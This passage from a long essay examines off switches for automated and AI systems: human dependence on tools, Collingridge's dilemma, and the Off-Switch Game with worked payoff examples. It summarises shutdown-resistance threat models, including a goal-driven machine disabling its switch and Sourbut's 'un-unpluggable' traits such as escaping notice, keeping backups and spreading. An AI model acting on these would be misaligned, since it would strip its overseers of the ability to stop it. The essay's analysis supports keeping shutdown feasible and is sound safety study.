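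There is still a case for off switches even though stopping a system can obstruct a fire engine or pay a supplier twice, because leaving it running while people fix it can also be dangerous. Knight left its system running while staff tried to fix it, and its losses grew. In San Francisco, letting the Cruise car complete its manoeuvre would have meant dragging the woman further, and the cars stuck in the blackout needed somebody to withdraw them from the streets. Cruise eventually changed which kind of stop followed a collision, so that the car would stay still.

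The objection is stronger against a switch with only one setting, especially if the person using it can't see what the system is doing. An official who cut the power to every robotaxi in a city would leave hundreds of them wherever they happened to be. It would be better for the official to order the service to stop by a certain time and let the operator choose how, with an immediate cut-off if the operator fails to act.

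Designers should also decide in advance how a system should stop when nobody has time to choose. A car at speed should normally pull over, but a car that has just hit someone should stay where it is. An agent that can spend money should probably lose its access to the money first, leaving people to sort out any remaining problems. A program that sets drug doses on a hospital ward is a harder case, because patients still need their drugs when it is off. In a planned shutdown, it should alert the nurses and keep working until one of them confirms that they have taken over.

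## The argument from dependence on tools, from Butler to the present

A nurse can take over from a dosing system only if she knows how to work out the doses herself. After ten years with the system, a ward may be full of nurses who never learned how, and nobody would dare to use the off switch even though it still worked.

Writers worried about dependence on tools long before there were computers. They claimed that a tool people depend on has stopped being a tool and has begun to govern its users. This claim combines a sound observation with a doubtful definition of a tool.

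### How people lose the ability to stop

The English novelist Samuel Butler, in *Erewhon* (1872), imagined a country that had destroyed most of its machines. Its people had been persuaded by a scholar's treatise, "The Book of the Machines", which warned that machines were evolving much faster than animals and would overtake mankind. The scholar also argued that people depended on machines. If they lost all their tools, and the knowledge of how to make new ones, they would be extinct in six weeks. He concluded that they couldn't give up machines altogether, but should destroy every one they could spare before machines gained an even firmer hold. The Erewhonians quarrelled for years over where to draw the line, especially over a mangle popular with washerwomen. They finally abolished everything invented in the previous 271 years, a limit that only just included the mangle.

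Butler traced the book's origin to "Darwin among the Machines", an article he had published in a New Zealand newspaper on 13 June 1863, in which he called for the destruction of every machine. If people couldn't do this, he argued, that showed they were already servants of their machines. Dependence alone doesn't prove servitude, since people can't give up farming either, and few consider themselves servants of their crops. Butler was at least half joking, and in a later preface he presented the machine chapters as an example of the misuse of analogy.

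Forster paid more attention to the stages in his short story *The Machine Stops* (1909). People live alone in underground rooms while a worldwide Machine supplies their air, food, music and conversation. Visiting the surface requires a respirator, but hardly anyone wants to go, so the authorities abolish respirators and few people object. Later the music develops strange gasps and the bath water begins to stink. People complain at first, then get used to it. When their beds stop arriving, the committee in charge of repairs admits that the repair system itself needs repair. As the whole system fails, some of the crowd in the tunnels yell for respirators.

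People in the story become helpless without deciding to. They get rid of equipment that nobody uses, a saving any administrator might make. They keep other things running, such as the mostly empty airships that fly on schedule, only because stopping them would be more trouble. As each worker learns his own duties better, he understands his neighbour's less, and no one alive understands the whole Machine, though officially it is still "the creation and the implement of man".

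In *Computer Power and Human Reason* (1976), Joseph Weizenbaum, the MIT computer scientist who wrote the early chatbot ELIZA, argued that a computer becomes indispensable once so many other structures rely on it that removing it would wreck the whole system. He admitted that this was close to a tautology, but it was a useful reminder that installing a computer can be irreversible, which is not how most buyers think of a purchase. He also disputed the common view that American government and business had needed computers to cope with the post-war world. They came to need computers, he argued, after using them to reorganise.

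The social critic Ivan Illich applied a similar idea to whole cities in *Tools for Conviviality* (1973). He called the dominance of a type of product, rather than a brand, a "radical monopoly". If one company sells all the fizzy drinks, a thirsty person can still drink water. But in Los Angeles, he wrote, cars had shaped the city in a way that practically ruled out walking and cycling. People there could choose between a Ford and a Chevrolet but had little choice about driving. Ill Will's *Illich as Revolutionary*, a commentary on his work, places the threshold at the point where a tool begins to "paralyze autonomous action".

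Illich's most instructive example is burial in Mexico. A generation before he wrote, families did nearly everything themselves except dig the grave and bless the body. When funeral homes opened in the big cities, they struggled to find clients because people still knew how to bury their dead. In the 1960s the funeral homes gained control of new cemeteries and began to sell packages, and by the time Illich wrote, legislators were making their services compulsory. Families therefore began to lose the option of burying their own dead while the skill was still common.

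He thought people generally discover a radical monopoly "only when it is too late", partly because each user's own contribution seems trivial. He observed that many more people are against cars than against driving them.

The German philosopher Martin Heidegger thought the trouble lay partly in people's attitude. In his "Memorial Address", a 1955 speech included in *Discourse On Thinking*, he called technical devices "indispensable" to everyone to some degree and considered it foolish to attack them blindly. But he warned that people find themselves "firmly shackled" to devices without noticing. His remedy, which he called releasement, was to use devices while staying free enough to let go of them at any time. Elsewhere, as 1000-Word Philosophy's *Martin Heidegger on Technology* (2025) explains, he described a habit of treating nearly everything, including the devices themselves, as "standing-reserve",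 a stockpile ready for use. Somebody with that habit is unlikely to plan for the day when a device is unavailable. The philosopher Iain Thomson applies this thinking to AI in *Heidegger on Technology's Danger and Promise in the Age of AI* (2025), which ends with a chapter on a "free relation" to technology.

Releasement is of limited use as practical advice, because a commuter in a city without buses still needs a way to get to work, however calm their attitude to technology. Heidegger accepted in the same speech that people can't avoid using devices, so he must have meant a mostly inner freedom.

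In *Autonomous Technology* (1977), the American political theorist Langdon Winner made a more practical proposal, which was to disconnect parts of technical systems for a while to learn which habits and institutions depend on them. He called this "epistemological Luddism", though it did not involve destroying machines. One simple version was to leave a broken system unrepaired and watch what happened. San Francisco's blackout of December 2025 was an unplanned experiment of this kind, since it revealed how much Waymo's cars relied on a small remote staff. Such experiments can hurt people, so a hospital that wants to know whether its nurses can still calculate doses should begin with a classroom test.

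### The argument in steps

None of these authors set out the argument formally, but together they suggest something like this:

1. A tool is something its user can stop using at a bearable cost.
2. Long use of a tool wears away the skills and alternatives that the user would need without it.
3. Past some point, the cost of stopping is therefore more than the user can bear. By step 1, the thing is then no longer a tool.
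4. A user who cannot stop has to accept whatever continued use requires, so the thing now sets terms for its user.

Whether a cost is bearable depends on the reason for paying it. A company might put up with a week of chaos to stop a system that is leaking customers' data, but not to stop one that writes dull letters. For an off switch, a sensible standard is whether the user could afford to stop for ordinary reasons, such as a defect or a court order. (How much such a stop costs, and how to weigh it, is the subject of the next section.)

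Step 2 is a generalisation with many exceptions. People who own dishwashers, for example, still know how to wash plates. Whether AI tools erode their users' skills has to be measured, and researchers have begun to do so.

Step 3 need not follow from step 2. Calculators have left many adults rusty at long division, but most could relearn it in an afternoon. Losing a skill traps people in dependence only if the loss is large or slow to repair. A fallback that takes a week to rebuild might be good enough for a marketing department, but it would be useless in an intensive care unit.

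Step 4 has the weakest wording, because a thing can't set terms as a landlord can. Either the thing has physical requirements, as a steam engine needs coal and a car needs roads, or a person who controls it makes demands. The difference affects the remedy, since changing suppliers can free a customer from a greedy company but won't free a commuter from needing roads.

### The word, the control and the freedom

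If the argument is about the word "tool", it fails, because a tool is still a tool when someone depends on it. A very short-sighted bus driver would lose her job without her spectacles, but they are still a tool. People may hesitate to call a pacemaker a tool, but only because the patient doesn't wield it, and it doesn't become a different kind of object when the patient's own heartbeat fails. People call electricity infrastructure because millions share it and run other things on it. A farmer who can't milk his cows without a diesel generator is just as dependent, but nobody calls the generator infrastructure.

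Anyone can define "tool" as step 1 does. Step 3 then means only that a thing no longer fits the definition, which users could have worked out from what they would lose by stopping. The same objection applies to the popular version in Pawlowski's *When Does Technology Stop Being a Tool?*, a business newsletter essay that describes AI as turning from a tool into infrastructure that nobody can opt out of. Whether people can opt out matters regardless of what they call AI.

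The argument is more plausible if it is about control. Customers who can leave have some influence over a supplier, because it risks losing their business, while those who can't leave have to rely on contracts, complaints and the law. But dependence affects control very differently in the three examples. Spectacle wearers can go to any of thousands of opticians, and no optician can dictate what they read. Pacemaker patients have less control. In 2017 the US Food and Drug Administration approved a software fix for about 465,000 pacemakers that hackers could in principle have reached, and patients could neither write the fix nor install it at home. A household has no control over the power station, and its supplier could charge almost anything if the law allowed it, which is why regulators often limit prices.

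Dependence lets other people set terms, and how far they can go depends on competition and law. This version of the argument applies even to well-meaning suppliers, because a supplier who changes a product for good reasons still imposes the change on customers who can't leave. Dependence on a supplier's decisions became a practical matter for users of Claude in 2026, as a later section describes.

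The version about freedom is the hardest to assess. People who can't stop using something seem less free, even if nobody takes advantage of them, but it isn't clear whom they are less free than. People can badly need a tool that didn't create the need. If the bus driver takes off her spectacles, she sees about as badly as if she had never owned any. Most pacemaker patients are in a similar position, since their heart trouble came before the device.

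A large city that lost its electricity for good today would be worse off than the same city in 1850, which had wells, candles, coal stoves and horses, and people who knew how to use them. Modern tower blocks also need electricity for their pumps and lifts. Step 2 is about this extra loss, beyond the loss of the benefit itself, which makes an off switch harder to use than it was at the start. Spectacles are a poor objection to the argument because step 2 isn't true of them.

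Even so, few people would choose the city of 1850. City dwellers became more dependent when they gave up the stove and the well, but they are much better off and gained far more options than they lost, so it seems odd to call them less free overall. Illich's answer was that people get better transport or better health only if experts decide what "better" means. But his own judgement of such things was shaky. He wrote that feeding people at the time would only lead to more starvation by 1985, because populations were growing and the green revolution, the spread of high-yield farming, had failed. In fact, the share of people going hungry in poorer countries fell.

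A related reply is that people have always depended on one another. Most people can't grow their own food or set a broken leg, and they are freer for not having to. Illich could accept this, because he wanted "individual freedom realized in personal interdependence" (quoted in Ill Will). A skill that one person has lost may also survive in others. A hospital whose nurses can't calculate doses is at less risk if its pharmacists can, as long as enough of them are on duty at night.

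Philosophers in the republican tradition, such as Philip Pettit, would add that people are unfree if somebody else could interfere with them at will, even if that never happens, so a slave with a kind master is still unfree. On this view, depending on a supplier reduces freedom to the extent that nothing stops the supplier from withdrawing or changing the product at will. This objection supports firm contracts and regulation at least as much as it supports giving up the product.

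### Devices as part of the person

Steps 1 to 4 assume that the user and the tool are separate. Andy Clark and David Chalmers questioned this in *The Extended Mind* (1998). They imagined Otto, a man with Alzheimer's disease who writes everything he needs to know in a notebook. When he wants to visit a museum, he looks up the address, just as someone else would recall it. Clark and Chalmers think the notebook is part of his memory if it is always at hand and he consults it readily and trusts what it contains. Asking whether Otto could stop using his notebook would then be like asking whether other people could stop using their memory.

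Butler had already tried a similar argument in a second newspaper article, which treated machines "from a different point of view". It became the basis of a passage in *Erewhon* in which another writer answers the scholar. This writer argues that machines are extra limbs and that man is a "machinate mammal" who carries some of his limbs around and leaves others lying about. He loses the debate, and the Erewhonians get rid of their machines.

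Critics of the theory such as Fred Adams and Kenneth Aizawa object that close interaction with a thing doesn't make it part of the mind, any more than a lever becomes part of an arm. If Clark and Chalmers are right, Otto loses no freedom by having to keep the notebook, but taking it away from him is much worse than it would otherwise be. They themselves said that interfering with a person's surroundings could sometimes have the same moral significance as interfering with the person.

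That makes the theory an awkward defence of dependence on commercial AI. Otto owns his notebook, and its contents stay the same until he changes them. A company that runs an AI model on its own computers can alter it overnight or close Otto's account. If the model is part of his mind, the company can switch off part of his mind. It might be more natural to say that such a service doesn't qualify, because it isn't reliably available and users should check its answers before trusting them. Clark argues in *Extending Minds with Generative AI* (2025) that people have always used both brains and tools to think, and that they now need to learn which AI systems to trust, and when. That seems right, but it leaves open what they should do if a trusted system disappears.

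### Depending on a product and depending on a kind

A carpenter needs a hammer, but if hers breaks, she can quickly buy another. She depends on a kind of tool, not a particular product. Suppose she has built her workshop around a computer-controlled cutter whose files no other machine can read. If the maker goes out of business, she loses years of designs. She depends on that particular product, even though other carpenters manage well without any such machine.

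Illich made much the same distinction when he contrasted the dominance of a type of product with the dominance of a brand. The distinction applies directly to off switches. A company that can move its work from one AI model to another in a day can easily stop using a defective one. But it may be unable to cope with an order that stops every model of that kind, because its staff can no longer do the work themselves. A second supplier protects it against losing one model, but to withstand losing all of them it needs people who can do the work, or older software that does it well enough.

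A second supplier offers less protection than it seems to. Suppose a firm uses three AI services and each is unavailable on 1% of days. If the failures are independent, the chance that all three are down on the same day is

0.01 × 0.01 × 0.01 = 0.000001,

or one day in a million. But suppose that on one day in a thousand, a single event takes out all three, such as a failure at a data centre they share or a government order covering the whole industry. That event is a thousand times as likely as the coincidence. Adding a fourth supplier would do almost nothing about it.

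Remedies for dependence on one product can worsen dependence on that kind of product. Illich thought consumer protection had done this for cars. He argued that when buyers organise to get safer cars and better roads, they gain confidence in cars, and society comes to rely on them more. A rule that let customers move easily between AI models might have a similar effect, because managers who no longer feared being stuck with one supplier would hand over more work to AI. It would probably still be a good rule, but it wouldn't stop people from losing their skills.

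The distinction also affects how to run Winner's experiment. If a bank switches off one AI model for a day and staff quietly use a rival company's model, the test shows only that the bank can do without the first product. To find out whether it can do without this kind of tool, the bank has to switch off the rival model too.

### Collingridge's dilemma

In *The Social Control of Technology* (1980), David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology policy, explained why it is hard to stop dependence on a technology early. While a technology is new, people can change it easily but don't yet know which of its effects will need changing. By the time they know, industries and habits have grown up around it, and change has become slow and expensive. One of his examples was a British royal commission on motor cars in the 1900s, which thought the worst problem was the dust they threw up from untarred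 roads. Illich described the same problem in Mexico City, where traffic grew for years while the sky stayed clear, and then smog set in within a couple of years.

A clinic that uses a model to summarise letters could fall into the trap on a small scale. Suppose the clinic handles 100 letters a week and the model leaves out an allergy in one letter in 5,000, or about one a year. In the first month, going back to human typists would disrupt the clinic for only a day, but nobody has a reason to do it. By the time staff have seen three or four mistakes and noticed a pattern, the typists have left and the appointment system can read only the model's format.

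Collingridge didn't think better forecasting would solve this. He recommended choosing technologies that remain cheap and quick to correct, and looking hard for mistakes. An off switch is one such measure, but it only lets people stop the system. The clinic would also need to keep a typist or two in practice and store its letters in a format that other software can read. Both would cost money every year and seem wasteful in most years.

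Late changes can succeed. Engineers built car engines and refineries around leaded petrol for decades, yet every country has now stopped selling it for ordinary cars. Governments also phased out the chemicals that were destroying the ozone layer, although refrigerators all over the world contained them. In both cases, substitutes let people keep using cars and refrigerators. Trying to eliminate the machines themselves would presumably have gone much worse. By analogy, withdrawing one AI model should remain feasible for a long time if good replacements exist, but withdrawing a whole class of models may become difficult quite early.

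### Recent versions about AI

Some recent writing on AI starts from the fear that systems will resist shutdown, but also identifies dependence as an obstacle. Officials at the British Foreign Office asked the AI researcher Oliver Sourbut whether people could simply unplug an AI system that became too dangerous. His reply, *Can't we just unplug it?* (2023), sets aside whether the system would have a motive to prevent this and lists six properties that would make it "un-unpluggable": it could gain power quickly, escape notice, have backups, have people depending on it, have defences, or spread.

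Sourbut compares dependence on AI with dependence on banks that are "too big to fail". When people have built other valuable things on a system, removing it causes collateral damage. That damage is a reason to keep the system, and it gives those who would suffer it a motive to oppose removal. Asking whether "we" can unplug something is therefore misleading, since the people who want it off may not be the people who would be harmed. For example, a regulator might be ready to stop a model that thousands of small firms would fight to keep.

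Sourbut also gives an example from biology. When early photosynthesis put oxygen into the air, it killed almost all earlier life, and now most living things can't do without it. Dependence can develop this way without anyone planning it or even liking the change at first. For AI, he suggests either avoiding dependence on powerful, unproven systems or preparing ways to relieve the damage when people have to shut one down. He expected dependence to cause the most immediate difficulties, as much through emotional attachment as through economic need. He argues by analogy and doesn't measure how dependent anyone is, but a hospital or a ministry could start on either remedy.

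Butler's scholar feared that people would come to need machines, but *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), by Jan Kulveit, Raymond Douglas and colleagues, warns that institutions may stop needing people. Companies need workers and customers, and states need taxpayers and soldiers, which gives ordinary people some power over both. If AI does the work, funds the state through taxes on its profits and staffs the army, that power weakens. This could happen even if every AI system did exactly what its owner asked, because companies and governments that kept people in charge would lose ground to competitors that didn't. Forster's hero expressed a similar fear when he said of the Machine that "if it could work without us, it would let us die".

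The paper relies on historical comparison rather than measurement, and its main premise is open to doubt. Pensioners and severely disabled people have little economic power, yet many states look after them, if imperfectly. Votes, law and sympathy evidently give them some protection. A defender could answer that those protections grew up in states that needed most of their citizens, and nobody knows how well they would work in a state that needed hardly any. AI might also strengthen people's position, for example by giving every citizen a capable adviser and advocate. But companies and governments would have better-funded advocates, so this would help only if citizens still had some way to make them listen.

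The two kinds of dependence can reinforce each other. As people lose the skills to run an institution, it has less reason to keep them, which leaves fewer people who could take over if somebody switched the AI off. Competition makes it hard for anyone to reverse this alone. A company that shut down its AI managers for a month to retrain human ones might lose customers to a rival that kept its own running, so companies may need to agree on such exercises or have a regulator require them of everyone at once.

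## The off-switch game: what the power to stop is worth

Keeping people who could take over from an AI system costs a company money every year. One benefit is that switching the system off remains a practical option. A small mathematical model from AI research helps to estimate how much that option is worth, and how quickly its value falls as people come to depend on the system.

### A machine that can wait for an answer

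*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) examines when a machine would have a reason to let a person switch it off. A machine built to pursue a fixed goal usually can't achieve that goal once it is off, so its best plan may include disabling the switch. As co-author Stuart Russell had put it elsewhere, "you can't fetch the coffee if you're dead". The paper proposes building the machine to do what is best for a person, but leaving it uncertain what that is.

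The game has two players, a person and a machine that is about to do something, such as booking a hotel for her. Let U be the value to her of the machine going on with its plan. U is negative if the plan would harm her. She knows U, but the machine has only a probability for each value U might take. It moves first, and can act at once, switch itself off, or announce its plan and wait for her decision. Stopping counts as 0, which gives these payoffs:

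| Machine's move | If she would stop it | If she would let it go on |
|---|---|---|
| Act at once | U | U |
| Switch itself off | 0 | 0 |
| Wait | 0 | U |

If the machine can't ask the person, acting is worth E[U], the average of U weighted by the probabilities, and switching itself off is worth 0. The best it can do is the larger of the two, max(E[U], 0). If it can ask and waits for the answer, the person lets it go on when U is positive and stops it when U is negative. The result is max(U, 0) each time, or E[max(U, 0)] on average.

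Whatever U turns out to be, max(U, 0) is at least as large as U and at least as large as 0. Its average is therefore at least E[U] and at least 0, so

E[max(U, 0)] ≥ max(E[U], 0).

Waiting is never worse than the other two moves. It is strictly better if U could be either positive or negative, because the person will then sometimes overrule the machine's best guess.

In *Off-Switching Not Guaranteed*, Neth (2025) works through an example of Russell's. An assistant called Rob could book Alice an expensive hotel, which is equally likely to be worth anything from −40 to 60 to her. Booking without asking is worth 10 on average. If Rob asks, Alice approves 60% of the time, and the hotel is then worth 30 to her on average, so asking is worth 0.6 × 30 = 18. The extra 8 comes from Alice preventing bad bookings, which have a 40% chance and would be worth −20 to her on average.

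The inequality assumes that the person knows whether going on would be good or bad for her, chooses accordingly, and can answer and stop the machine without any loss. If she instead pressed the switch at random, letting the machine go on with probability *p*, waiting would be worth *p* × E[U], which is never more than the larger of E[U] and 0. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues compare being switched off by such a person to being struck by lightning. *The Veto Variable* (2026) similarly concludes from the game that a machine has a reason to leave a human veto alone only to the extent that it treats the veto as information about its goal or a correction of its mistakes.

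The result also assumes a machine that is already trying to serve the person. *Corrigibility Transformation* (2025) points out that how to build one is a difficult open problem.

### The same sum from the person's side

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues were interested in the machine's incentive to let people switch it off, but the same inequality also gives how much the switch is worth to people. This applies even to a machine without a goal, such as Knight Capital's router.

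Let U now be the value to a company of keeping a system running, compared with never having adopted it, and suppose for the moment that stopping is free. The company's expected value is E[U] without a switch and E[max(U, 0)] with a perfect one. The difference is E[max(−U, 0)], the average loss the switch prevents.

This figure for what a working switch is worth to the company doesn't depend on whether future systems will resist being shut down, which is still in dispute. Thorstad (2026), in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, argues that the existing arguments for expecting trouble in a catastrophe need substantial extra assumptions and evidence.

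Economists had found the same gap between E[max] and max(E) four decades earlier. Arrow and Fisher's *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* (1974) studied activities with uncertain environmental costs, and Claude Henry published a similar analysis the same year. Suppose a government can develop a piece of wild land now or decide later, when it will know more about what the land is worth. If it commits now, it can only choose the option with the higher expected value, which gives max(E). If it waits, it can choose whichever option turns out better, which gives an expected value of E[max]. The difference is the option value, sometimes called quasi-option value.

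*Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics* (Fisher, 1997) shows that this difference can't be negative and has the same form as the value of being able to postpone an investment. The difference doesn't depend on a dislike of risk, so a company that cares only about average outcomes should still be willing to pay for an off switch.

*Quasi-option value*, a chapter in the OECD's guide to cost-benefit analysis, gives three conditions for such a value: uncertainty, an irreversible choice, and a chance to learn more before making it. The third matters a great deal for off switches, because the power to stop is worth nothing if nobody will ever find out that U is negative. Knight was in roughly this position while its warning e-mails went unread.

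It is less clear how large option values are in practice. According to the OECD, 158 people surveyed about cleaning up Clear Lake in Iowa valued a year's chance to learn more at over 75% of their average willingness to pay. But a study of Costa Rican forests found that option value mattered much less than ordinary questions such as what the forests were worth to the rest of the world.

The OECD also notes that irreversibility comes in degrees. Farmers who clear an ancient forest can sometimes let a new one grow, but its ecology will be different. Replacing human staff with an AI system is similar, since the company can usually rehire and retrain people, though doing so costs money.

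### Adding the cost of stopping

Call this price D, the cost of stopping. It is what the company loses by switching the system off, compared with never having adopted it. D grows as skills fade and other systems adapt to the tool. A stop is then worth −D instead of 0, so the company should stop the system only if U is below −D. With a perfect switch, it gets the larger of U and −D. The switch therefore adds

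max(U, −D) − U = max(−D − U, 0)

in each case, and is worth E[max(−D − U, 0)] on average. A rise in D reduces −D − U for every value of U, so the average can only fall or stay at zero.

As an illustration with invented numbers, suppose that a company's new system is sound with probability 0.9, in which case keeping it is worth 10. With probability 0.1 it has a serious defect, and keeping it is worth −50. The units could be thousands of dollars. Without a switch, the system is worth

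E[U] = 0.9 × 10 + 0.1 × (−50) = 9 − 5 = 4.

A perfect switch changes nothing when the system is sound. When it is defective, the company avoids a loss of 50 but pays D, so the switch is worth 0.1 × (50 − D) as long as D is below 50:

- At D = 0, it is worth 0.1 × 50 = 5.
- At D = 20, it is worth 0.1 × 30 = 3.
- At D = 50, it is worth 0.1 × 0 = 0, because stopping costs as much as the defect.

At D = 50 the switch may still work perfectly, but the company would gain nothing from pressing it.

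Real switches also stop systems that have nothing wrong with them. Suppose that the company stops a sound system by mistake 5% of the time. The chance that the system is sound and that somebody stops it is 0.9 × 0.05 = 0.045. Each such mistake costs the company the 10 it would have gained, plus D. The net value of the switch is therefore

0.1 × (50 − D) − 0.045 × (10 + D)
= 5 − 0.1D − 0.45 − 0.045D
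= 4.55 − 0.145D.

This reaches zero at D = 4.55 ÷ 0.145, or about 31. Dependence reduces the value of the switch both by lowering the gain from a justified stop and by increasing the loss from a mistaken one.

It also changes how sure people need to be before they press the switch. If the company thinks the system is defective with probability *q*, keeping it is worth 10 × (1 − *q*) − 50 × *q* = 10 − 60*q* on average. Stopping is worth −D, so it is better if *q* is above (10 + D) ÷ 60.

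| D | Value of a perfect switch | Value with 5% mistaken stops | Probability of a defect needed to justify a stop |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 | 4.55 | 17% |
| 10 | 4 | 3.10 | 33% |
| 20 | 3 | 1.65 | 50% |
| 30 | 2 | 0.20 | 67% |
| 40 | 1 | −1.25 | 83% |
| 50 | 0 | −2.70 | 100% |

With no dependence, a one-in-six chance that the system is defective is enough to justify stopping it. At D = 40 the threshold is 83%, so the company should keep running some systems that are more likely than not to be defective. The negative values would apply to an automatic trigger that kept making the same mistakes. People could avoid them by not using the switch, but its value would then be zero.

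Dependence can still be worthwhile. Companies let skills lapse and rebuild their work around a tool because this saves money or makes the tool more useful. Suppose doing so raises D from 0 to 20 but also raises the gain from a sound system from 10 to 13. With a perfect switch, the company would get 0.9 × 13 − 0.1 × 20 = 9.7, compared with 9 before. If the gain rose only to 12, it would get 8.8 and would have done better to keep its old staff. But the savings show up every month, while D doesn't appear in the accounts until the company tries to stop.

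The sums also depend on whose losses they include. Suppose other people, such as customers who receive wrong bills, bear 45 of the 50 lost through a defect. The company loses only 5, so it has no financial reason to stop a defective system once D exceeds 5. If everyone's losses are counted and only the company bears D, stopping is worthwhile until D reaches 50. When D is between 5 and 50, the company won't use its switch unless a court or regulator intervenes or it acts out of conscience.

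### People who press at the wrong moment

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues knew that people make mistakes. Their example is a driverless car taking a toddler to nursery school, which should obviously not offer the child a big red off switch. They modelled a person who is more likely to err when little is at stake, and assumed that the machine's uncertainty about U follows a bell curve with mean μ and variance σ². The advantage of waiting over the best of the other two moves is then

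σ² × (how steeply her chance of saying yes rises with U) − |μ| × (the chance that she overrules the machine's best guess).

The first term is the value of the information in her interventions, which grows with the machine's uncertainty and with her ability to tell good plans from bad ones. The second is the loss her interventions would cause if they were random. A machine that is certain of U can learn nothing from her, so waiting is a bad choice if there is even a small chance that she will make an error. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) reaches the same result with a different model of human error.

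Designers can't solve this by making the machine as uncertain as possible, because it would then be useless. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues found that the machine is most valuable when its uncertainty matches the evidence, and less valuable if designers add more uncertainty to make it defer. Thorstad objects more broadly that technical solutions to the shutdown problem impose a high "safety tax" on performance.

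Wängberg, Böörs and colleagues (2017), in *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of The Off-Switch Game*, dropped the assumptions of a bell curve and a particular pattern of errors, and showed that the machine's best move depends on just five numbers. These are the chance that the plan is good, the average gain if it is good, the average loss if it is bad, the chance that the person decides correctly about a good plan, and the chance that they decide correctly about a bad one.

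In the company's case the five numbers are 0.9, 10, 50, 0.95 and 1. Waiting is then worth 0.9 × 0.95 × 10 = 8.55, which is 4.55 more than running on regardless, the same figure as in the table at D = 0. Separating the two kinds of error is useful because dependence affects them differently. As D rises, a missed stop matters less and a mistaken one matters more. If the company also missed a fifth of the defects, the switch would be worth

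0.1 × 0.8 × (50 − D) − 0.045 × (10 + D) = 3.55 − 0.125D,

and would lose its value at a D of about 28 instead of 31.

Neth's version of the hotel example shows how few errors can make asking worse than not asking. This time the hotel is worth between −10 and 90 to Alice, so booking it without asking is worth 40 on average. Asking is worth 0.9 × 45 = 40.5. But if Alice gives the wrong answer, or Rob mishears her, more than about 1.2% of the time, Rob does better by not asking. The threshold is so low because Alice would rarely need to object, and her objections would prevent only small losses.

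Off switches for very reliable systems have the same problem, because alarms have to be more accurate when defects are rarer. If only 1% of systems had the defect in the company's example, a perfect switch would be worth 0.01 × 50 = 0.5 at D = 0. Mistakenly stopping 5% of the sound systems would lose 0.99 × 0.05 × 10 = 0.495, nearly all of that value.

Neth's conclusion is about machines that decide for themselves whether to defer. That decision depends on the probabilities the machine starts with, which he argues are presumably as hard to get right as the goal itself. If Rob starts with strange assumptions about Alice, it may ignore her when she is right, which is another reason to put the switch outside the system.

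### People who know less than the machine

In the original game, the person knows everything relevant. Garber, Subramani and colleagues (2024), in *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game*, studied what happens when she doesn't. In their main example, a woman asks an AI assistant to delete some files. Only she knows whether her computer runs version 1.0 or 2.0 of its operating system, and only the assistant knows whether its code was written for the old version or the new one. All four combinations are equally likely, and running the code has these payoffs:

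| Her computer | Old code | New code |
|---|---|---|
| Version 1.0 | +3 | −5 (the computer crashes) |
| Version 2.0 | −1 (nothing happens) | +5 |

If the assistant always asks, she can't tell which code it has. She says no on version 1.0, where running the code would yield −1 on average, and yes on version 2.0, where it would yield +2. The overall average is 1. They do better if the assistant asks only about new code and runs old code without asking, which loses at most 1. She then knows that any code it asks about is new, so she says no on version 1.0 and yes on version 2.0. The average becomes (3 − 1 + 0 + 5) ÷ 4 = 7/4.

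So under the best plan, the machine can sometimes act without asking the person, even if she is perfectly rational and the machine wants exactly what she wants. If one side knows everything that the other knows, that side can safely make all the decisions. Telling the person more never lowers the best achievable payoff, but when each side knows something the other doesn't, the best plan can then have the machine ask her less often.

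The game's payoffs assign no value to the habit of asking. A company might gladly give up three quarters of a point per task for an assistant that always asks, especially if it isn't sure the assistant shares its aims. The model also assumes that asking takes no time or effort and that there is only one decision to make.

Tong (2026), in *A Contextual-Bandit Oversight Game with Two-Sided Informational Asymmetry*, adds a cost of asking. In the leading example, a warehouse robot is about to take an item from a high shelf at speed. Its sensors have detected a failing bracket, which the human operator can't see. The grab is worth 430 if the shelf is sound and −840 if it isn't. The operator puts the chance of a bad shelf at 30%, so from where she stands the grab looks worthwhile:

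0.7 × 430 − 0.3 × 840 = +49.

She would intervene only if she put the chance of danger above 430 ÷ 1,270, or about 34%. Asking her costs 100 and wouldn't change her decision, so the robot doesn't ask, and the stack comes down, even though everyone involved wanted to avoid this and the off switch worked. The remedy is an understanding that the robot asks only when it has detected a hazard, so the operator knows to stop it whenever it asks.

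Tong assumes that stopping the robot costs nothing. If stopping it cost the warehouse 200, because the orders could no longer go out by hand, the operator would intervene only if she put the chance of danger at about 50% or higher. Dependence on the robot therefore makes warnings more expensive to act on and makes it more important that they are believable.

### Other attitudes to risk and information

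The inequality also assumes that the machine maximises average value and expects to learn from new evidence as probability theory prescribes. Neth points out that designers may want something else, since people often give extra weight to the worst outcome or dislike acting on unknown probabilities, and might want their machines to do the same. But a machine with either attitude will sometimes turn down free information because it might be misleading, and then it has less reason to consult people. Even a machine that maximises average value may have reason to avoid information if it isn't certain that it will process it correctly. Some doubt would be justified, because exact updating is too hard to compute in many realistic cases.

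Neth also distinguishes learning a person's opinion from deferring to it, which is a much stronger commitment. If the error rate in the hotel example is 2%, Rob loses nothing by listening to Alice, but it will book the hotel whatever she answers.

He concedes that nothing in the design of today's language models obviously corresponds to rules like these, which limits what we can predict about them from this work. The results may apply more directly to managers. A manager who focuses on the worst case might prefer not to commission a test of an AI system, for fear that a false alarm would force an expensive shutdown, and the temptation to avoid testing grows as D rises.

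### More than one decision

Most of these games end after one move, but a company can use an AI system for years, and D may grow over that time. In the illustration, a perfect switch would be worth 5 if the company could discover the defect while D was still 0, but only 1 if it couldn't discover it until D had risen to 40.

Some researchers have extended the game to more than one step. In *The Oversight Game* (2025), the machine learns over many steps when to ask and when to act alone. *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) builds on the game of Garber and colleagues and penalises any first move by the machine that permanently removes later options.

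Companies could apply a similar rule to themselves before they dismiss the last person who knows how to do the work. In the example with 5% mistaken stops, each unit of D reduces the value of the switch by 0.145, so a fallback that cuts D from 20 to 5 is worth 15 × 0.145, or about 2.2. The company should keep the fallback if it costs less than that. The true figure is probably higher, because a company also incurs D when a supplier or a government switches the system off.

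## The Pentagon and Claude: seven months to give up one AI tool

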